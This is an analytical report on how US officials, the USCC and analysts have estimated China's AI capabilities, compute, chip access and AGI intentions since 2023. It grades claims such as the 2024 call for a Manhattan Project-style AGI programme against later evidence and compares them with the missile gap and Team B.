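# Worst-case estimates of China's AI progress in US policy debate since 2023

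## What the claims are about and how to judge them

Since 2023, American officials, congressional bodies, AI companies and policy analysts have argued over how advanced China is in artificial intelligence. Many of their claims are alarming: that China is racing to build machines as capable as people at nearly everything, that its models have matched American ones, that its companies hold large hidden stocks of chips that US law bars them from buying, or that they owe their progress to theft. Critics reply that Washington has a history of overrating its rivals. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat China as too far behind to matter.

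US policy depends on whose estimates of China's AI progress are right. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission) advises Congress, and the top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence. The US government has also changed its rules on chip sales to China at least six times since October 2022, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

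### Four questions that run together

People who argue about how good Chinese AI is are usually estimating four things: how capable Chinese models are, how much computing power China has, how it obtained both, and what its government intends. You can infer little about the others from any one of them. A country can have strong models and few chips, or many chips that it bought legally, or plenty of both and a government with no particular interest in building AI that is smarter than people.

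Anyone can observe the capability of a published model. Most of the models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Some are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers set by training), so anybody with enough hardware can run and test the model. People disagree about which tests to use, but not about whether the model exists. Outsiders can't check claims about secret models in Chinese laboratories this way. Nor can they check claims about how a published model was made, since its parameters don't show which chips were used to train it.

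Outsiders can only estimate China's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. They cannot count the chips in every Chinese data centre, so analysts work from company accounts, factory output, court papers and press reports. They usually convert the result into H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure chips by their processing power relative to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. Chips differ so much in power that a count means little unless the types are known. By this conversion, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips come to about 126 H100e, while a batch of roughly 80,000 chips, half of them the newer B200, comes to about 141,000 H100e.

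A count in H100 equivalents (H100e) leaves out the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips. For the Chinese market, Nvidia produced the H800, with slower links between chips, and later the H20, with fewer processing cores but fast memory that suits it to running models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

Claims about how China obtained its models and chips can be only partly checked against public information. Nvidia tells investors what it sells to China under licence, so those sales are nearly as easy to check as a published model. Smuggled chips mostly become public knowledge when prosecutors bring a case or a dealer talks to a reporter, so any estimate of smuggling beyond those cases is an extrapolation.

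Claims about intentions are the hardest to judge. Analysts must infer intentions from speeches, plans, budgets and conduct, and leaders may conceal their aims, disagree among themselves or be undecided. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The Commission's definition requires systems to be at least as good as people in every domain and, in the same sentence, better than the sharpest minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. A Chinese plan for very capable office software might therefore count as pursuit of AGI under a loose definition but not under a strict one.

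### Worst cases and honest ranges

A worst-case estimate puts a rival's capability or intentions at the alarming end of what the evidence allows. It is easy to confuse with the upper end of an honest range, partly because the two can be the same number.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, for example, has a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This means Epoch AI thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and 90% likely to be within the interval. If the remaining 10% splits evenly, there is about a 5% chance that the true value is above 1.6 million. These probabilities are degrees of belief, and they rest on judgement as well as data. Epoch AI's biggest source of uncertainty on the supply side was the share of smuggling that ever becomes known, for which it used a range of 10% to 80%.

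Smuggling would have supplied about a third of China's AI compute at the median estimate and most of it at the top of the interval. Someone who reports the median and both ends of the interval has given an honest range, while someone who reports only the top figure, that China has 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents, has given a worst-case estimate. A figure of five million would not count as a worst-case estimate, because this evidence doesn't support it.

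Working out the worst case is legitimate, and anyone planning a defence will want to know it. But a worst-case estimate misleads when it is used in place of the best guess, and it misleads more when it combines several worst cases. Suppose an analyst needs three independent quantities, such as the number of smuggled chips, the share that one laboratory controls and how efficiently it uses them, and for each picks a value that the truth has only a one in twenty chance of exceeding. Each choice looks defensible by itself, but the chance that all three quantities are that high is one in 8,000.

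Similarly, a company that wants to sell chips to China, or an official who wants to show that the rules are working, has a reason to quote only the low end.

Nobody has a comparable interval for China's intentions. To make a worst-case estimate of them, an analyst reads an ambiguous document or programme in its most ambitious sense.

### The missile gap and Team B

In the late 1950s, Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead of the United States in nuclear missiles. The alleged "missile gap" helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960 and helped justify a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

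In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence had a group of outside experts, Team B, review the evidence behind the official estimates of Soviet nuclear strategy. Their report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), concluded that Moscow was bent on global hegemony and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. It also predicted that the Soviets would have "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984. The scholar Raymond Garthoff, writing when most of the records were open, wrote that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong. The encyclopaedia article *Team B* quotes him, along with another assessment that lists the Backfire forecast among predictions "wildly off the mark".

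Team B's brief came close to asking for a worst-case estimate. The group was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates held, and the organisers deliberately chose members known for a gloomier view. Every Backfire bomber seen by then had equipment for refuelling in the air, so the aircraft could in principle reach the United States. Team B conceded that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, practised refuelling little and kept training flights short, all of which suggested a more modest purpose. It still concluded that they could well have designed the bomber for both roles. Team B was inferring Soviet intentions from what the aircraft could do, and going from "China is buying many chips" to "China is racing to AGI" is the same kind of inference.

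Team B's defenders have a point. An internal CIA comment, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, dismissed the charge that intelligence had consistently underestimated Soviet intentions as "far too simplistic", but found the central complaint, that analysts were putting too little effort into understanding Soviet motives, "close to the mark". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), the introduction to a reprint, argues that some of the faults Team B identified still distort American assessments of adversaries. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the affair but did not try to judge whose estimates were correct.

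None of this is evidence about China. Better intelligence disproved the missile gap by producing a low count of Soviet missiles, but that count has no bearing on how many chips are in Inner Mongolia.

### The chip rules since 2022

Several of the disputed claims turn on which chips Chinese companies could lawfully buy, and when. The answer has changed often.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad export controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips, which kept them just within the limits. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* explains that BIS came to think these versions still let China train models close to the cutting edge. BIS therefore changed the thresholds on 17 October 2023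 to cover them too. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. The H100, H800 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as does the H200, which comes up below.

The Biden administration's last large step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had already tightened controls itself on 9 April, when it told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence, and the company took a charge of about $5.5 billion, NBC Miami reported. The government then reversed course. In mid-July Nvidia said that the government had "assured" it of licences, according to AP News' *Nvidia to resume highly desired AI computer chip sales to China* (2025), and in August BIS approved the sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. But Beijing raised security concerns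 about the H20 and restricted imports, so trade did not simply resume.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalised the change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. BIS now considers licence applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Among the conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

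House committee records list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but with the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent and described a limited flow that also needed Beijing's approval. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in its third quarter and stopped shipping, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite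 US Approval* (2026). People can cite the approvals to alarm or Kessler's testimony to reassure, but neither measures how many chips had arrived by the end of 2026.

The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightens export controls by requiring licences for chips bound for data centres, in any country, that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

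Whether a chip in a Chinese data centre got there illegally depends on its model and the date it crossed the border, so any claim that a Chinese laboratory used "banned chips" needs to give the date. An H800 that arrived in the summer of 2023 needed no licence, but one that arrived a year later did. The H20 needed no licence until April 2025.

### Four grades

By December 2026 a claim made in this debate has met one of four fates.

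A claim has *held up* if later evidence supports it as originally worded, including any numbers and dates. It has *partly held up* if a substantial part survives and another part does not, for example if the direction was right but the number was far off, or the fact was right but the explanation was wrong. It has *failed* if later evidence contradicts its core. It is *untested* if no evidence has come out that could settle it. Calling a claim untested does not mean that it failed, and does not justify continuing to treat it as probable, which is how alarming claims about secret programmes tend to survive.

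Someone who says "China is three months behind" deserves some credit for risking being wrong, because the vaguer claim that "China is close behind" is almost impossible to disprove. The same grades apply to claims that China was weak or that export controls had stopped it.

Whether a claim proved true is a separate question from whether its author had good grounds for it. Suppose an official asserted in 2024 that China had a state AGI programme, but could point only to a general plan for industry, and Chinese archives later revealed that such a programme had begun in 2023. The official would have been right on poor evidence, and a government that acted on the claim would have been lucky. A careful analyst can also weigh all the available evidence and still be wrong. Over a long run, about one in ten of an analyst's 90% intervals should miss the true value; if fewer do, the intervals are too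 wide. Team B is a similar case if Garthoff and the CIA's commentator are both right, because its complaint about method was fair but its own estimates were bad.

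## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme

In 2024, American worry about Chinese AI led the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) to call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme. The Commission can recommend laws, but it can't pass them or fund programmes. Congress created it in October 2000, while opening up trade with China, to report every year on what that trade means for national security.

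Party leaders in the two houses choose the Commission's 12 members. Two members, Michael Kuiken (appointed by the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer) and Leland Miller (appointed by the Republican Speaker Mike Johnson), described how it works in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, a podcast interview about the 2025 report. The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report of about 800 pages. Commissioners set the agenda and the staff do the research. Miller said staff commonly pushed back with "No, I don't think you can base that on evidence."

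For the 2024 report, the Commission held six public hearings and heard 59 expert witnesses. One hearing covered emerging technologies, but none had AGI in its title. Intelligence agencies and other officials also gave commissioners classified briefings. The Commission puts the main insights from those briefings either in the public report or, "as appropriate, in a classified annex", so the public can't rule out that commissioners had secret evidence about China's AI plans.

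All 12 members voted to approve the report. The vote covered the whole document, including 32 recommendations on subjects as different as cheap parcels and biotechnology, so it doesn't show that every member thought China was racing to AGI. But the members did agree on the ten most important recommendations, and the AGI programme was first on that list.

### What the Commission asked for

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Commission defined AGI by two standards: being at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and beating "the sharpest human minds at every task".

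One of the two actions the proposal named was for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and others. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and a company will hesitate to build a huge data centre for a customer whose budget might disappear in twelve months. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit for longer.

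Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. Orders with the ordinary rating, DO, go ahead of commercial ones, and DX orders go ahead of both. A manufacturer of electrical transformers with a DX order for an AI data centre would have to fill it before a hospital's order and before most military orders. The Commission didn't list the items, and an "ecosystem" could include much more than chips.

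The recommendation doesn't include a budget, a deadline or a plan for keeping control of a system that outperforms all humans. It also doesn't mention China, though the word "racing" implies a competitor.

### The evidence in the technology chapter

Any publishable evidence the Commission had of a Chinese race to AGI would most naturally have appeared in its report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. There, the Commission described China as trying hard but mostly behind. It judged the United States to be ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total compute, and wrote that China was having "mixed success" across the main areas of competition. China's clear lead was in batteries and electric vehicles.

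The Commission cited an estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, claimed that its Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 when training language models, and beat it in some other tests. The Commission contrasted this claim with an analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, which found that the chip improved on its predecessor by less than Huawei advertised. Huawei had also switched on fewer of the chip's processing cores than before, probably because too many were faulty or because factory capacity was short.

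The Commission concluded that China, on its own and with current technology, was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips. But it cautioned that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing infrastructure that the commercial market needs. A country can therefore lag far behind in total compute and still have enough for its military.

The Commission also gave an example of Western observers underestimating a Chinese company. In 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Android, the operating system on its phones. Critics dismissed Huawei's replacement as a reworking of Android's open-source code. Five years later the replacement was running on more than 900 million devices, and the Commission warned that Huawei might manage something similar with AI chips and the software around them. This record is a good reason not to dismiss Huawei,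 though phones depend less on cutting-edge chips than training large AI models does.

On Beijing's aims, the Commission cited a 2017 government plan to make China a leader in AI by 2030 and the 2024 "AI+" initiative, which is meant to spread digital technology through the economy. It also recalled Project 596, the national effort that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, though that earlier crash programme is little evidence of whether China is running one now. The Commission also acknowledged that some state technology money is spent badly, quoting researchers who found that most "guidance funds", which mix public and private capital, "fail to live up to their ambitions".

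When the report came out, Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. The technology chapter supports only the weaker claim that the Chinese state is spending heavily and wants to lead the world in AI. Helberg's claim would need evidence that somebody in authority had chosen AGI as the goal and was hurrying to reach it first, and the Commission published none. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, later told the House Select Committee that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

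### Lovely's critique and the commissioners' defence

The journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique of the report on the day it was released. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's statement, which Reuters had printed unchallenged. He asked why the commissioners had left out solid evidence if they had any, though he did not claim that China wasn't racing. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

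Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The Commission repeatedly referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed; ChatGPT was launched on a model called GPT-3.5. It described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model", and wrote that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text", apparently a garbled paraphrase of a consultancy's definition. The technology chapter also contains an arithmetic error. It counts the data-centre clusters that three Chinese companies run abroad as 33, 28 and 22, but gives the total as 81 instead of 83.

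Lovely thought the definition of AGI was the most telling fault, because even a reader without technical knowledge can see that matching people and beating the best of them are different standards. An agency using that definition could announce success years before its systems beat the best specialist at every task, or keep spending long after they had matched ordinary human ability.

Most of these errors don't affect the main argument. Someone who confuses ChatGPT with the model behind it can still be right that AGI would upset the balance of power and that the first country to get it would gain a great deal. Lovely argued that mistakes this basic suggest nobody with the relevant knowledge had read the draft, and that readers should trust the rest of it less. That seems fair where readers have to take the Commission's word, as they do on what China intends. The errors matter less for the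 chip findings, because the Commission named the studies it relied on, so anyone can look them up.

There is also a problem with using China's public plans as evidence. Lovely pointed out that the 2017 plan reads like ordinary industrial policy, but views of AI changed enormously between 2017 and 2024. If Chinese leaders had secretly decided to race, they would probably have done so recently, and the 2017 plan would not reflect that decision.

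Lovely replied to that objection that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a race was itself fairly convincing evidence against one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the Commission was to find and publish signs of a race if one was under way. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of a secret Chinese AGI programme at 30%. If the Commission had an even chance of exposing such a programme, its silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 18%, but if it had only a one in ten chance, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. The smaller adjustment looks closer to right, because the Commission based its technology chapter on one hearing, consultations with experts and open sources, and there is no sign that it looked for a secret programme.

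The commissioners defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington with its R1 model. Kuiken argued that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. Asked about the danger of losing control of such a system, he accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, was more worried about the country being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

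Kuiken also recalled telling his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for warning.

This argument differs from Helberg's and is better, because Kuiken didn't need to show that China was racing. Anyone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will gain a large and lasting advantage can want an American programme even if they think a Chinese race is quite unlikely, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. His reasoning also makes it less likely that the classified annex contained proof of a Chinese AGI programme, since a commissioner who had seen such proof would have had little reason to argue from the possibility of missing one. However, secrecy rules might have left him no other argument to use in public.

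Unlike buying insurance, which doesn't make a fire more likely, declaring an American race to AGI might well make a Chinese one more likely, since Chinese leaders would have to wonder what Washington meant to do with the result. The case for the programme therefore depends partly on how they would react to it. That question did not come up in the interview as Axios published it, and Kuiken did not name any discovery about China that would lead him to relax his assumption.

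DeepSeek's release of R1 two months after the report gave some reason to expect surprises. But R1 surprised people about what a Chinese company could do, and did not show whether the Chinese government had an AGI programme.

### Where the idea came from

Kuiken told ChinaTalk that he had worked on the recommendation with Helberg and another commissioner, Cliff Sims. This and his account to Axios suggest that the idea came from the commissioners rather than from the staff's research. That would explain why so little in the technology chapter leads up to the recommendation.

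Others had made the comparison with the Manhattan Project earlier that year. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay widely read in AI and policy circles. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms, and found it plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In his view, huge numbers of automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and the resulting superintelligence would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. He thought that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal what it needed, and that China could build power stations and data centres fast enough to use it.

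Aschenbrenner therefore expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in what he called "The Project". He thought it might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with its big contractors more than nationalisation, which is close to what the Commission proposed five months later. He was more careful about China than Helberg was. He predicted an extraordinary Chinese effort if and when the Communist Party recognised AGI's importance, which implies he didn't think it had yet.

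In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. The draft also called for an immediate review of burdensome regulations and for industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. As the Post described it, the order aimed at military AI and lighter regulation, not AGI.

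It's hard to say whether either document influenced the Commission. The Manhattan Project is the usual American comparison for any large and urgent technical effort, and Kuiken mentioned neither the essay nor the draft order when he explained the proposal to Axios. The timing allows for influence, because the Commission didn't finish gathering material for the report until October 2024, although its hearing on emerging technologies took place that February, before both documents.

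### What Congress and the White House did

Congress did not take up the programme in the year that followed. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, and Congress was busy with its budget bill. Looking back on the recommendation after the 2025 report, Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the Commission had been "way ahead of the curve on that conversation", but he didn't claim that anyone had acted on it. The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had made government action unnecessary.

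Schneider's argument is reasonable if the aim was for AGI to be developed first in the United States, because private companies were by then spending more than any federal programme was likely to. But the Commission had asked for a programme to *acquire* AGI, and Kuiken had said that he wanted the US government to have it. A private company's model would not meet that aim, because the company controls it and chooses whom to sell it to.

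Some measures came close to parts of the proposal. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though these sums are tiny compared with what those companies spend. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which the order compares to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department to bring together federal data, supercomputers and AI models to speed up scientific research, but it doesn't make AGI the goal or give AI equipment a DX rating. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study the future of advanced AI, including AGI, which is far short of a crash programme.

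### The 2025 and 2026 reports

Nine of the Commission's ten key recommendations for 2025 are public, and none of them asks for an AGI programme. The first on the list, in USCC's *Recommendations*, is a single new agency to run export controls and sanctions. The Commission classified the remaining one and disclosed only that it relates to "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". It could be the AGI programme again or something else. When Schneider jokingly asked Kuiken whether it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken referred him to the classified annex.

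Quantum computing replaced AGI as the public technology goal, and Breaking Defense put it in the headline of *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The Commission wanted Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. It was unusually open about its reasoning, writing that for the purposes of the recommendation it "presumes that China is actively racing" to develop quantum computers able to break today's encryption, and that China is probably hiding the location and progress of its most advanced work.

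This is an explicit worst-case estimate. Readers can see that the Commission is assuming a race, which they could not tell from Helberg's statement to Reuters. However, the Commission also presumes concealment. If China is hiding its best work, the Commission would expect to find none of it, which makes the estimate very hard to correct. Team B had inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet aircraft, which could at least be observed.

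In its 2025 list, the Commission also proposed tracking technology on controlled chips and a move from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which Chinese customers could use certain advanced chips only through the cloud. Cloud providers would have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. The reasoning is that a provider can cut off a customer's cloud access but can't take back a chip that has gone to China.

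In 2026 the Commission's picture of Chinese AI became more specific. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper, found that China had gone "all in" on open models. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and parameters and charge far less than foreign competitors, so that more people adopt and improve the models, which attracts still more users. Developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Publishing leading models fits poorly with a secret race, although a laboratory could publish one model and hold back a stronger one. The policy may not last, because in November 2026 the USCC reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier models.

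Commissioners also travelled to China in 2026 but failed to get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies. Kuiken said in the USCC press release that this was "itself a data point". It is weak evidence, because a company with a secret AGI project would turn the Commission down, but so would a company that saw no benefit in meeting a body that recommends sanctions on Chinese firms.

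USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, with Schriver now chairing the Commission and Kuiken as his deputy. Its AI chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's effort to control the whole AI "stack", the layers of technology from the silicon wafer to the finished model. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reports the Commission's judgement that China has a "substantial" shortfall in compute, mainly because of US export controls. Chips from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind those from the American firms Nvidia and AMD. China also trails in high-end chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software to match CUDA, the Nvidia system that most AI developers use to program its chips.

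This is close to what the Commission found in 2024, though it now had two more years of evidence. The Commission, which has recommended stricter export controls for years, is more confident about the cause of the gap than the evidence easily allows. Crediting the controls with most of the gap requires estimating how many chips China would have bought and made without them.

In the alarming part of the report, which concerns the military, the Commission wrote that China was "seeking to evade U.S. export controls" to get the chips it needs for "intelligentization", the Chinese army's term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. It also found that Chinese firms had been using Nvidia chips remotely, in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. The Commission had proposed in 2025 that Chinese customers rent chips, but under licence conditions and with identity checks.

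*算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, adds that procurement records from 2019 to 2025 show units linked to the Chinese military repeatedly seeking A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cyber security, nuclear simulation and AI development. Tenders don't establish that the units obtained the chips, but the article reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, did obtain both H200 chips and rented computing power.

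AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) put the military search in its headline, though it could as easily have led with the shortfall, which comes from the same report. The two findings are consistent, since an army short of good domestic chips will look for foreign ones. But the size of the national shortfall offers little reassurance about military use if, as the Commission wrote in 2024, national security uses need only a fraction of the compute that commercial uses do. None of the uses in those procurement records requires AGI.

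By 2026 the Commission seems to have stopped arguing publicly for the AGI programme. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and named AI, chips and data security as the report's main themes. Neither Stan nor 吳 reports a renewed call for an AGI programme, though short news articles leave out most of a list that long. The commissioners' public appearances also suggest the change. On 3 December 2026 Kuiken and Miller argued for tighter chip controls and stronger enforcement because, they said, China still can't make enough chips to meet its own demand. The AI chapter's full title ends with "Part One", so the Commission evidently plans to return to the subject.

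## Whether China is racing to build AGI

People who say that China is racing to build AGI may mean that Chinese companies are trying to build it, that the Chinese state wants it, or that the state is running or funding a crash programme to get it before the United States does. Jacob Helberg's 2024 statement to Reuters implied the third, but much of the evidence people offer for a race is about the companies.

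In 2025 ChinaTalk published a useful guide to the dispute, written as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a Sceptic. One anonymous writer wrote both sides, so it doesn't record a real exchange between two people, but the arguments still come up. The writer thought the Sceptic had the better case, especially on government policy, and warned that a debate about early 2025 might soon be out of date.

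### What the companies say they want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies have said they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, called it his company's "destination". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described it as the company's "ultimate goal" in early 2025. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that by September, Wu considered AGI a certainty and had made superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, the ultimate goal instead.

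Founders have reason to talk this way whatever they believe, because ambitious goals attract investors and researchers. Wu's argument was openly commercial. He reckoned that wages make up half of world output, so AI that could do more than 80% of what people can do would create the world's largest industry. That threshold is lower than the Commission's. Some of his competitors were less convinced. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that "we" didn't yet know how to get there.

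*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of expert interviews, cites leaked remarks from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that show Liang's devotion to building AGI. These remarks are harder to dismiss as salesmanship than the earlier evidence because Liang wasn't speaking for publication, although the audience was still investors.

Chinese companies have also begun to talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. According to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum in March 2026 that she could already see a workable path to "self-evolution". The headline is stronger than the article, in which Chow describes Chinese companies and researchers as "beginning to broach the subject". According to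 *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

How urgently the companies are pursuing AGI is less clear. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. But he too described them as fast followers that hope to borrow American laboratories' work on security and on making AI behave as intended. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, in an essay that Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to think human-level AI will need experience of the physical world, and so expect it to emerge slowly through robotics rather than suddenly through software. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence,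 though Alibaba would be an exception if Wu meant what he said.

Still, the claim that leading Chinese companies seek AGI has held up. Chan (2026) told the House Select Committee that Chinese policymakers don't have that goal, but accepted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. He thought the industry as a whole cared more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots.

### One phrase with two meanings

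The evidence about the state comes mainly from official documents, and much of it depends on the meaning of the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Chinese writers use the phrase for AGI, but also for AI that can handle many different tasks, such as ChatGPT.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, stressed the importance of developing 通用人工智能, often translated as "artificial general intelligence", and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before. The Believer argues that the leaders must have meant human-level AI, because everyone was discussing it in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The Sceptic answers that party newspapers usually clarify such announcements, and that a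 *People's Daily* op-ed did so a couple of months later. The op-ed cited the Politburo meeting and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, which it described as systems that can do multiple tasks. This doesn't prove what the Politburo meant, but it is better evidence than the English translation.

The term 通用人工智能 sometimes does mean AGI in the ordinary English sense. In 2020, the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a research institute with the term in its name, and the institute's task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of human beings. But at a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", where 通用 ("general") means the opposite of "industry-specific". Johnson nevertheless treats that meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy.

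Official enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") doesn't extend to superintelligence. In a January 2026 *People's Daily* dialogue, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), the commentator Peng Fei said people talk about general artificial intelligence with great enthusiasm, and treated superintelligence as a separate matter.

Specialists disagree about how to translate a term in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy from 2026 to 2030. The plan mentions exploring paths to 通用人工智能. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute translates the term as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Johanna Costigan, one of the forum's editors, translates it as "general-purpose AI" and points out that American definitions of AGI usually rest on human-like intelligence, while the Chinese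 term describes what the tool is used for.

### The case that the state wants AGI

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, has made one of the most complete arguments that the Chinese state wants AGI. He begins with the 2017 national AI plan, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, listed mathematical models and theory for general artificial intelligence (通用人工智能) among its research topics. Official "new-generation AI" therefore included general AI from the outset, and Johnson reads later uses of that label as including it too. In October 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into the unexplored frontiers of AI. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1, he told the Politburo that China must "win the advantage" in the field.

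Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and calls the 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement". But a leader who wanted only better factories and weapons could have given either speech. It is also hard to think of a Chinese AI policy that would count against Johnson's conclusion, because he treats wide deployment and frontier research as parts of one strategy that support each other. A policy to put AI into hospitals therefore counts as evidence of an AGI goal, just as a policy to build superintelligence would.

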